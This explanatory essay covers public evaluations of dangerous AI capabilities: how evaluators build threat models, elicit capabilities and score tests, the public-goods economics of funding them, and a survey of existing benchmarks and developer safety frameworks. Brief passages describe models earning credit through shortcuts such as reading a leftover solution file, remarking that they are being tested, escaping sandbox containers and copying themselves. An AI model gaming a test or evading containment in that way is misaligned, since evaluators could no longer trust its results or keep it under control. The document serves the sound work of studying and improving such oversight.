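# Public evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities: who should produce them and who would use them

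## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what makes one public?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests are run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and most check whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons or with breaking into computer networks. Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger protections before release, and governments use them to track what the technology has made possible.

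*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as how far a model could move an adversary along a path to misuse. A high score does not mean that anyone has been harmed, because actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filter on its output. A 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, a research group, also separates capability ("What can the AI do?") from inclination ("What would the AI do?"). A model may be able to help an attacker but refuse because its developer trained it to, so evaluators who want to measure the underlying capability often ask for a version without the refusals.

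The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this testing themselves. They publish some of it in model reports or "system cards", which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a new model. Third-party evaluators, which are neither developers nor governments, include the research non-profit METR. Academics also build tests, such as New York University's NYU CTF, a collection of hacking exercises.

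The British government's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes its working methods in some detail.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By November 2026 it had become CAISSI, because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The centre published its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek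 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as CAISI, which is still the most convenient name for it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

### How an evaluation is made

Evaluators start from a harm and work back to a test. In one invented case, a criminal with no training in computer security wants to break into a small accountancy firm's file server, copy its client records and demand money for them.

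The evaluators first write a threat model, an account of the steps that lead to the harm and of who would take them. Here the criminal has to find the server, notice that it runs out-of-date software, turn a published description of a flaw in that software into a working break-in, and copy the files. If security specialists say most amateurs give up at the break-in, that is the capability that matters, because an AI model that supplied it would remove the obstacle now protecting the firm. AISI regards the threat model as indispensable, since without it nobody can translate a score into a statement about risk. It also warns that detailed threat models often need highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

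The evaluators can't have a model attack a real accountancy firm, so they build tasks to stand in for one. They set up forty practice servers, cut off from the internet, each with an old security flaw and a text file containing a random string of characters. The model has to break in and report the string, a format security people call "capture the flag". This is only a proxy, and it may be a poor one, because the practice servers could be tidier than a real office's machines or lack the alarms that would catch an intruder. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count the validity of proxy tasks among the core assumptions behind evaluations, alongside thorough threat modelling and adequate elicitation. They argue that developers should have to state and justify such assumptions, many of which nobody can yet justify well.

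Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing power and sometimes extra training. In the example, the model at first gets into 4 of the evaluators' 28 practice servers. It refuses some tasks and misreads the instructions for others. The evaluators then obtain a version without refusals, give it a command line, rewrite the prompt and allow it more time. It now gets into 17, although its underlying knowledge has not changed. A low score therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the evaluators tried. AISI conceded in 2024 that its own methods had "a long way to go" before they approached what a well-motivated attacker could extract.

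Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they report results for. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States, recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, two to five tasks go to initial exploration, 70–80% to tuning and 20–30% to the final score. An evaluator might split the forty servers into sets of 2, 28 and 10.

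A program can score this test by checking whether the model reported the right string, but evaluators still have to choose how to count repeated attempts. Suppose the model makes five attempts at each of the ten reserved servers. It gets into four servers every time, two never, and the other four on four, three, two and two attempts. It has then succeeded in 31 of 50 attempts, or 62%, but has got into eight of the ten servers at least once, or 80%. The 80% figure suits a threat model in which the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 62% figure suits one in which a failed attempt raises the alarm. Evaluators can also give partial marks for finding the flaw without exploiting it, to distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is nowhere near.

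Evaluators need a comparison and a threshold to judge what a score of 62% means for safety. For comparison, they recruit volunteers without security training, who get into 20% of the servers using only web search. As the threshold, they decide before testing the model that an average success rate above 50% will count as removing the amateur's obstacle and will oblige the developer to add protections. The model's score exceeds the threshold, but ten servers are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 91%. A careful rule would specify in advance whether the estimate or the bottom of the interval has to exceed 50%.

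Real thresholds are often vaguer than this. In 2024 AISI said that specifying in advance which results would cross each threshold was a longer-term ambition. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level to leave a safety buffer. The company says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is reducing that buffer. The same review gave the framework 50% for justifying that its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers, because it found a stated intention to elicit strongly but no argument that the effort would be enough.

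### What the different formats can show

Question sets are the cheapest format. For the accountancy case, they might ask which flaw fits a given description, or why an attempted break-in failed. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open-ended answers reveal more. Evaluators usually have another language model mark open-ended answers against a rubric written by experts, after checking a sample of its marks against human ones. Good answers show that the model has knowledge and can troubleshoot, but not that it can break into anything. Question sets also become saturated over time, meaning that the top models all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

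Agent tasks give a model tools and let it act in a loop. In an early example from 2023, recounted by Convergence Analysis, METR had four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude attempt twelve tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. All four found a password stored in a file system. None managed to trick a university student into giving up login details, and one researched the wrong person of the same name. Those models are long out of date, but the exercise shows that agent tasks can record where in a chain of actions a model fails. In cybersecurity, agent tasks are usually capture-the-flag exercises. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls these exercises invaluable for judging whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks.

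A cyber range is a larger test environment that simulates a network of many machines. In the example, the model might start on the receptionist's laptop and have to find the file server, obtain a password for it and move to it without locking itself out. A range tests whether a model can combine steps it can perform individually. How well success on a range predicts success on a real network depends on how closely the range resembles one, particularly on whether anyone is defending it.

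Evaluators run an uplift study to measure what happens when a person uses the model, which none of these formats does. The study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Half of a group of amateurs would attack the practice servers with the model and half with web search alone, and the difference between the groups' results would be the uplift. This format tests the threat model most directly, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to find tasks that are informative without being harmful.

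This kind of study is also getting harder to do well. METR found one reason in its research on software developers, which is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools in an early 2025 experiment. When METR began a larger experiment that August, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed the mix of volunteers. American guidance on how to run such studies is still at an early stage. NIST opened the first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for comment on 24 November 2026.

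Evaluators choose the order of the formats largely by how much time and effort each takes. AISI described a plan to begin with automated tests that take a few days, and to add manual elicitation and some expert probing if the results looked worrying. It would run full expert probing and uplift studies, which can take several weeks, only after a large jump in capability or a concerning finding.

### Building, running and interpreting

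Different organisations can do different parts of this work. A university could build the forty servers, AISI could run the test on a model before its release, and a regulator could decide what 62% means for the public. Building a test means setting the threat model, the tasks and the marking criteria. Running it means applying these to a particular model, which requires access to the model and often a lot of computing power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits its guidance to running existing tests, and doesn't cover building them or interpreting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of January 2026, also starts with selecting a test rather than building one, but it goes on to cover analysing and reporting the results.

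The division is not strict. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a result accurately can take extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. A regulator who did not know that the practice servers had no alarms would read too much into the 62%. Some elicitation methods also have to be tailored to a specific model, so the people who build them may need as much access to that model as the people who run the test.

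### Degrees of openness

An evaluation is public if at least its results and method are published. Evaluators can also release several other things, and it helps to think of these as successive levels of openness.

| Rung | What a reader would get in the accountancy example | What the reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The model succeeded in 62% of attempts | Compare it with other models on the same test |
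| Method | The threat model, tools, computing budget, scoring rule, volunteers' score and threshold | Judge whether the score supports the conclusion |
| Sample tasks | Two of the forty servers | Judge how hard and how realistic the tasks are |
| All tasks | All forty servers | Look for gaps in coverage and broken tasks |
| Code | The software that prompts the model and marks its answers | Repeat the test, given the tasks and access to a model |
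| Run records | Everything the model typed and received in the 50 attempts | See why it failed, and whether its successes were genuine |

Organisations do not always climb the rungs in order. By 2024 AISI had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and had published results for four language models from major companies. But it also wrote of building trust in its findings "without revealing our full testing methodology", so outsiders could not use the software to repeat AISI's tests. An organisation may also keep test material secret on purpose. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. The programme begins with models that handle images and text and does not test for dangerous capabilities, but the same reason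 for secrecy applies to tests that do, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score higher than its abilities justify.

A full account of an evaluation's method has many parts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories, because developers' reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. Some readers also get more information than others. Several developers share many details of their evaluations with national institutes and other chosen organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. A test that looks closed to the public may therefore be fairly open to AISI.

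Run records matter because a model can get credit for a task without doing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists known shortcuts, including searching for the answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment, and tells evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs. The logs may also show the model remarking that it is probably being tested. Suppose that in 7 of the 31 successful attempts the model never broke in, but read the string from a set-up file an engineer had forgotten to delete. The true score would be 24 out of 50, or 48%, which is below the threshold. A reader who had the results, the method, all forty tasks and the code, but not the run records, might never find out.

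## Why call these evaluations a public good?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Street lighting is an example. Paul Samuelson described the first property, now called non-rivalry, in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second, non-excludability, in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Neither property depends on who produces the good. British shipowners helped to pay for lighthouses through port dues, and governments often sell electricity, which is a private good. So calling evaluations a public good doesn't settle whether a government should produce them, but it does give a reason to expect that people acting separately will pay for too few.

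### How much is enough?

A baker should make another loaf if one buyer values it at more than it costs. Many people use the same public good at once, so their benefits add up. The efficient amount is the point at which the marginal benefits to all n users, added together, equal the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is what one user gains from a further unit, and MC is what that unit costs.

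A hypothetical test measures whether an AI model can help amateurs break into small firms' networks. It costs $2 million, spread evenly over four batches of tasks, and nineteen organisations would use it if somebody published it. The cost is plausible. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), a proposal from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, puts the labour for one existing test of AI agents at nearly $1 million and suggests budgeting $5 million for an ambitious new one.

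| Users (invented figures) | Gain to each | Gain to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 regulators | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 AI developers | $200,000 | $0.8 million |
| 10 universities | $40,000 | $0.4 million |
| 3 insurers | $100,000 | $0.3 million |
| All 19 | | $2.7 million |

No regulator, university or firm would gain anything close to the test's $2 million cost, so none of them would buy it alone. Together they would be $700,000 better off with it. Suppose that, of the $2.7 million total benefit, the first batch of tasks contributes $900,000, the second $700,000, the third $600,000 and the fourth $500,000. A fifth batch would add only $300,000, because it would mostly repeat what the first four tested. The efficient test has four batches, because the fourth adds as much benefit as its $500,000 cost and a fifth would add less.

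The users might still fail to pay for the test. If all nineteen split the cost in proportion to their gains, each regulator would pay about $444,000 and have a net gain of $156,000. But a regulator would do better to pay nothing and let the other eighteen fund the test, since it would then keep its whole $600,000 gain. The other eighteen would gain $2.1 million in total, just enough to justify the cost. If neither regulator pays, the remaining users gain only $1.5 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody builds the test.

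People free-ride less than this arithmetic predicts. In the laboratory games that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, each player receives some money and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. Total contributions are typically 40–60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall as the game is repeated and rise when players can talk face to face. Evaluations may follow the same pattern, with some supplied voluntarily but too few. A government trying to fill the gap would have to guess its size, because users have a reason to understate what a test is worth to them if their answer decides how much they pay.

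### How well the label fits

Published results and methods fit the definition well. A Canadian regulator can read a score, or a description of how evaluators obtained it, without making either less available to a Japanese regulator. Several organizations can also use the same test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reports that the British and American government institutes both used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

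Evaluation results are always non-rival, but they are non-excludable only once someone publishes them. A developer can easily withhold a score in an internal report. The economic argument therefore covers both producing evaluations and releasing existing ones.

However, evaluations require computing power, funding and specialised staff, which are all rival and excludable, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A virologist who spends a week writing questions for one company can't spend it writing them for another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found signs that such experts are scarce, using data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' pay in their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter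 of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the view that good tests get more expensive as models improve, but it offers little evidence about what those tests are worth to society.

Test items fit the definition of a public good less well than results do. A university can run a published item without making it less useful to others, but a developer that trains a model on the item can make it a less reliable measure. A published item is therefore closer to a fish stock, which is open to all but can be depleted. Esposito and Zhang conclude that evaluators should protect the items still in use while publishing how they write, check and retire them.

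A test that only members can use is a club good, which is non-rival but excludable. Examples include a biological test that governments share only among themselves and tests that developers pool under a confidentiality agreement. A club can solve the payment problem by charging for entry. In the invented example, the two regulators and four developers could form a club and exactly cover the $2 million. The universities and insurers would then lose $700,000 of benefit that would have cost nothing extra to provide. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, published on Econlib, the economist James Buchanan calls the strict definition of a public good "highly restrictive", and few real goods meet it fully. Evaluations are a mixture, and "public good" most accurately describes the parts that are safest to publish.

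Calling these evaluations a "good" also assumes that their effects are beneficial. IFP argues that developers improve whatever a prominent test measures, and wants the government to commission tests for that reason. This effect is welcome in drug discovery. But a public ranking of models by their skill at breaking into networks could lead developers to improve that skill, and the resulting harm would have to be weighed against the benefits to the ranking's users.

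### Why private supply falls short

Esposito and Zhang model the shortfall with one number, α, the share of a test's social value that its producer can capture. A planner acting for everyone would keep investing until the value of a further improvement equals its cost. A private producer counts only α times that value, so it stops sooner whenever α is below 1. In the invented example, a company able to collect 75% of the users' gains would build two of the four batches, because the third would bring in $450,000 but cost $500,000. At 50% it would build none. The result follows from the assumptions, and the real value of α is an open question, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge.

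AI developers differ from most private producers because the evaluations test their own products. Esposito and Zhang argue that this leads to too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. They expect developers to seek flattering results mainly by choosing what to include, and to try harder as more depends on the score. On a dangerous-capability test, unlike an ordinary benchmark, the flattering score is often a low one, because it spares the developer the expense of extra protections. A developer can get a low score just by making little effort to elicit the capability.

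Developers also pay mainly for tests of their own models, to inform their own release decisions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a survey of 75 public system cards, found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards were internal. Developers report less on topics that matter less to a launch. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources, found that developers' reporting on topics such as bias and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial.

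Finally, companies have reasons to keep good evaluation methods to themselves. The prompts and tools that bring out a model's hacking skill may also make it a better coding assistant, so a developer that published them could help its competitors. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem between states, which may withhold safety tools to keep a technological lead even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

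### The case for transparency, claim by claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes transparency about dangerous-capability evaluations as crucial for building trust in AI development. Trust is hard to measure and can be misplaced, so the case is easier to judge when split into four narrower claims.

Outsiders may catch mistakes that the developer missed or preferred not to find. In the accountancy example, a reader with the run records could have cut the model's score from 62% to 48%. To show how often this happens, researchers would need to count the published evaluations that outsiders have rescored and report the share whose conclusion changed. They could also plant errors in evaluation reports, give some reviewers a summary and others the full records, and compare how many errors each group finds. The AI Security Institute argues that independent testers can verify companies' claims without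 a conflict of interest, but a tester with private access can do that too, so the case for publication depends on showing that a wider audience finds more mistakes.

Publication could also let readers compare developers, but only if somebody tests the models on the same tasks, with similar tools and a similar amount of effort. If every company published results from a different in-house test, readers would have more results but no way to compare them. A ranking of models would be good evidence if it stayed much the same when different evaluators repeated the test with other prompts and larger budgets.

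The claim about duplicated work is the most economic of the four. Esposito and Zhang write that companies are solving the same evaluation problem separately "at enormous aggregate cost", but they give no figure. Estimating the saving would require finding out how much developers spend on near-identical tests and how much of that spending stops when a public test appears. Some repetition is useful, so eliminating it saves money without losing information only when the repeated work teaches nobody anything. The AI Security Institute sees great value in several teams approaching the problem from different angles, and Thurnherr and colleagues count replication as an advantage of funding third parties.

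Public accountability means that a developer behaves better because people can see its results. Evidence for this would be cases where a published result led a company to strengthen its protections, or a regulator to act, when a confidential briefing would not have. The effect is hard to show because the companies that publish most may already be the most careful. A rule requiring all developers to start publishing on the same date would give researchers a cleaner comparison.

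The four claims require different degrees of openness. To check a score properly, people need the run records. To compare developers, they need results and a detailed method, and to avoid duplicating work, they need the tasks and code. Holding a developer accountable might require only the results and the thresholds that the developer set in advance, which are among the least risky things to publish.

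### Who uses the label, and who they think should produce the tests

Most explicit uses of the label "public good" apply it to AI safety as a whole. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, adopted the label in Venice in September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to encourage AI safety institutes and emphasises independent audits. The reason given in the passage quoted by Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* is that the risks are global. This use is looser than the economic definition, because a remedy for a global risk is not necessarily non-rival.

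Blomquist and colleagues come closer to discussing evaluations when they observe that people can share open-source evaluation tools and testing frameworks widely without loss of value. They also warn that the label "public good" could blur the responsibility of the few companies and states building the most powerful models, and could discourage companies from investing in research that everyone expects them to give away. Esposito and Zhang claim most directly that a well-designed frontier benchmark is a public good "in the technical sense". They mean capability benchmarks in general, and their advice to protect live test items limits the claim.

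They would prefer the evaluations to come from a publicly funded institute modelled on NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose models it tests. IFP proposes that the American government commission tests from outside experts instead of building them itself. Its proposed office would start inside an existing agency such as NIST, with about ten programme managers and $50 million for a one-year pilot covering five evaluations. IFP designed the plan mainly for scientific priorities such as faster clinical trials, so a government would have to adapt it for dangerous capabilities.

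*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund run as a non-profit. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no developer hired its own. This resembles the port dues that paid for lighthouses, in that the people who benefit pay through something they are already buying. However, the assessments would become a public good only if the fund also required them to be published.

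### Could a market of evaluators supply enough?

Thurnherr and colleagues give the best reasons for a market of private evaluators. Several competing evaluators could produce better tests than one public body, and private firms can take risks on new methods that a cautious agency would avoid. A government institute can also lose its budget, which would leave a country that relied on it alone with no evaluator. They propose that governments help start the market with grants, accreditation and shared tools, and later only oversee it.

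Private safety inspection has worked before. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the first TÜV began as an association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. They suggest that insurers could do something similar for AI by cutting premiums for companies that pass credible assessments. Insurers would want those assessments to be accurate because they would have to pay for a disaster.

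The comparison is weaker when most of the victims are strangers. A factory owner whose boiler explodes loses a factory, but most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on people with no connection to the developer whose model helped the attackers. Unless the law makes developers liable for that damage, neither they nor their insurers have much reason to pay to assess the risk. Koivula and Tlaie accept that strong liability laws are necessary and that risks this large and widespread are difficult to insure.

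A developer that only needs a certificate wants something different from an evaluation than an insurer does. The post *Would more model evals teams be good* asks whether evaluators competing for large clients would win business by being lenient. Buyers might have trouble noticing, since they have little to judge evaluators by. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes independent evaluation as a growing but still young field that falls short of the trust infrastructure AI needs. Leicht also observes, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, that safety-focused donors pay for forward-looking evaluations that the narrow market for assurance can't cover.

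A market could therefore supply a lot of testing for identifiable customers, particularly if liability gave those customers a reason to want accurate results. Evaluators would have less reason to publish their methods, compare rival developers, or test for dangers that no current customer faces. Governments and donors could pay the same competing evaluators to do this work and require them to publish it.

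Such spending might displace some private money. Studies of public radio cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that each dollar of government support reduced private contributions by only 12–19 cents. But AI companies are unlike radio donors, and might well drop an in-house test once a good free one existed. That would save money if the public test were at least as informative, but information would be lost if the company's test covered something the public one missed.

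## What can the public see today, and what is missing?

Anyone can now read evaluations of AI models in four domains: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous work (including AI research), and persuasion. Universities, non-profits and governments made most of these tests, and AISI has published at least one test or study in each domain. The table lists the main evaluations, the rungs of openness each has reached, and whether it still distinguishes between the best models.

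| Domain | Evaluation and maker | What is public | Does it still separate the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench, 40 hacking exercises (Stanford University, 2024) | Results, method, all tasks, code | No. The best models solve nearly all of them |
| Cyber | Two cyber ranges (AISI, 2026) | Results, method | Less and less. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks |
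| Biology and chemistry | WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions, some on cyber (Center for AI Safety and partners, 2024) | Results, method, all tasks, code | Poorly. It tests knowledge that top models mostly have |
| Biology and chemistry | LAB-Bench, biology research tasks (FutureHouse, 2024) | Results, method, most tasks | Parts of it were close to saturation by early 2025 |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions (SecureBio and partners, 2025) | Results, method, sample tasks | It had room left in April 2025, but a model had already passed the average expert |
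| Autonomous work | RE-Bench, seven AI research tasks (METR, 2024) | Results, method, all tasks, code | Doubtful. Its human comparison is eight hours of work, which is short for current models |
| Autonomous work | Time-horizon suite, software tasks of varying length (METR, 2025) | Results, method, sample tasks | Only while some tasks are too long for the best models |
| Autonomous work | RepliBench (2025) and SandboxEscapeBench (2026), both by AISI | Results, method | Unclear. AISI's first published scores predate the current top models |
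| Persuasion | Experiments on conversational AI (AISI, 2025) | Results, method | Each new model would need new volunteers |

Cybench tests AI models on exercises from professional hacking competitions. Open Philanthropy wrote in early 2025 that the hardest ones take people days. The best models now solve nearly all the exercises, so the test can measure little further improvement.

When models score near the top of a test, the test can miss important differences between them. Suppose one model completes 97% of separate hacking steps and another completes 99%. On a forty-task test, the expected difference between them is less than one task, which would be hard to notice. But if an attack needs twenty such steps in a row, without retries, the 97% model finishes it 54% of the time and the 99% model 82% of the time.

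Cyber ranges chain steps together in this way, so they can distinguish between models for longer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish, so the ranges are also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models.

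The public biology and chemistry tests are mostly question sets, and chemistry gets the least attention. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions. The Virology Capabilities Test is more demanding than WMDP because it asks about practical problems in laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. When it was published in April 2025, virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. o3 still got more than half the questions wrong, so the test could still measure progress, but the model had already passed the expert average, the most natural point of comparison. A score above the experts' also doesn't show how much an amateur could achieve in a real laboratory with a model's help.

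An October 2026 AISI study tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting access to such a tool once a paper describing it is public.

For autonomous work, METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The measure has no maximum, but the test tasks only go up to a certain length. Once a model completes nearly all of the longest ones, the estimate depends on a few failures and becomes very imprecise. Models have improved quickly on shorter tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put success on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023.

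AISI's own two benchmarks in this domain address more specific dangers. RepliBench covers the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of a container, an isolated software environment where companies and evaluators often run agents.

Persuasion has the fewest reusable tests. AISI's large experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how AI conversations affect people, which a program cannot score by itself. AISI's RealityTest benchmark, from June 2026, is easier to repeat and covers five languages, but it tests honesty more than persuasive power, because it checks whether an AI system admits to being an AI when a user asks. Developers also have less reason to pay for persuasion tests, because few of them treat persuasion as a severe risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*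 found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research.

### What developers disclose

Besides system cards for individual models, developers publish safety frameworks, which state what they intend to do for all their most capable models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025.

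System cards are the main public source of scores for new models, but they are hard to compare. Most of the evaluations they cite are internal, and some cards are much more detailed than others, even within the same company. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, explains part of the variation. Companies choose their methods to suit their resources, the capabilities they expect a model to have and the setting in which they plan to deploy it.

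The frameworks are easier to assess side by side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the point and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged them within four areas that counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

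Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring promise among the twelve on each criterion would have reached 54%, so most could have improved a lot by copying promises that others had already made.

Four of the results bear directly on what the public can see:

| What SaferAI looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Third parties can replicate the evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, no other company higher |
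| The company shares its evaluation results | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, Google DeepMind 43%, lowest score 0% |
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capability | Eight of the twelve at 10% or below |
| External evaluators can publish without interference | All twelve at 0% |

These percentages rate what companies' published frameworks cover, not what the companies have done. Anthropic's 50% for replication means that its framework addresses replication in moderate detail but leaves important gaps, and the company can still decide whether to involve anyone. It doesn't mean that outsiders have repeated half of its tests. A company with a zero for non-interference has published no promise that an external evaluator could rely on after discovering something embarrassing, but the score isn't evidence that the company has suppressed a finding.

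SaferAI scored only the written frameworks, and companies may do more or less than they have written down. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The final version of xAI's framework also omitted specific capability thresholds that had been in a draft, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and its score for Anthropic is based on a version of the company's policy that was replaced in February 2026.

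Vague promises are also safer for a company than precise ones. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. If a company commits to a number, a regulator can check whether the company met it. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but argues that the frameworks are partly meant to provide this kind of accountability.

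Some important developers disclose less than any of the twelve. When SaferAI did its assessment, Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had promised a framework but not published one, and DeepSeek had not promised one. Both make capable open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

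The lack of disclosure matters somewhat less for these models because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. But outsiders still need good tests to run, so public tasks and code are especially useful for evaluating models from the developers that say least about their own testing.

### Two earlier diagnoses

People who build evaluations were complaining about the limits of evaluations well before the current models appeared. In November 2024, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* argued that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good evaluations existed and underestimated how long they took to build. Apollo is a third-party evaluator, so it stood to gain from the extra funding it recommended, but its examples are specific enough to judge on their merits.

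Some rules relied on tests that nobody had built. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are supposed to identify with "appropriate technical tools", but the EU had not yet said which capabilities it meant. The tests that did exist covered only a few of the ways harm might occur. Apollo called them spot checks, a judgement it based on conversations with developers, government institutes and academics. It acknowledged that it had not interviewed them systematically.

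Apollo also pointed out that tests can be faulty. SWE-bench, a popular set of 2,294 software problems, contained many that were badly specified or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a reliable version. Even a sound test can be hard to learn from. Apollo's results for OpenAI's o1-preview appeared in that model's system card, but Apollo struggled to turn them into clear recommendations, partly because nobody had defined which results would be alarming.

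The last problem was elicitation. Apollo knew of no principled way to measure how hard an evaluator had tried to draw out a model's capabilities, or to put an upper limit on what the model could do. It compared the problem to jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into answering harmful requests. Developers test for jailbreaks before release, but users have often found new ones within days or hours. A few evaluators with a few weeks are similarly unlikely to discover everything that millions of users will.

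Apollo predicted that the gap would widen unless funders acted. More capable models can do more things, so evaluators need more tests, and more complex ones. Developers would also contest results more fiercely once a bad one could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

In its early 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said that existing tests were inadequate, the science behind them was immature, and third-party evaluators had too little access to models. It argued that existing tests could rule out a danger but not establish one. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't carry out a sophisticated attack, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Open Philanthropy counted Cybench among these tests because its exercises measure a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability and don't directly test skills such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.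 It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of danger.

Developers could once point to their models' failures on easy tests as evidence of safety. Saturation is so damaging mainly because that evidence disappeared when the models began to pass, and passing the same tests isn't strong evidence of danger.

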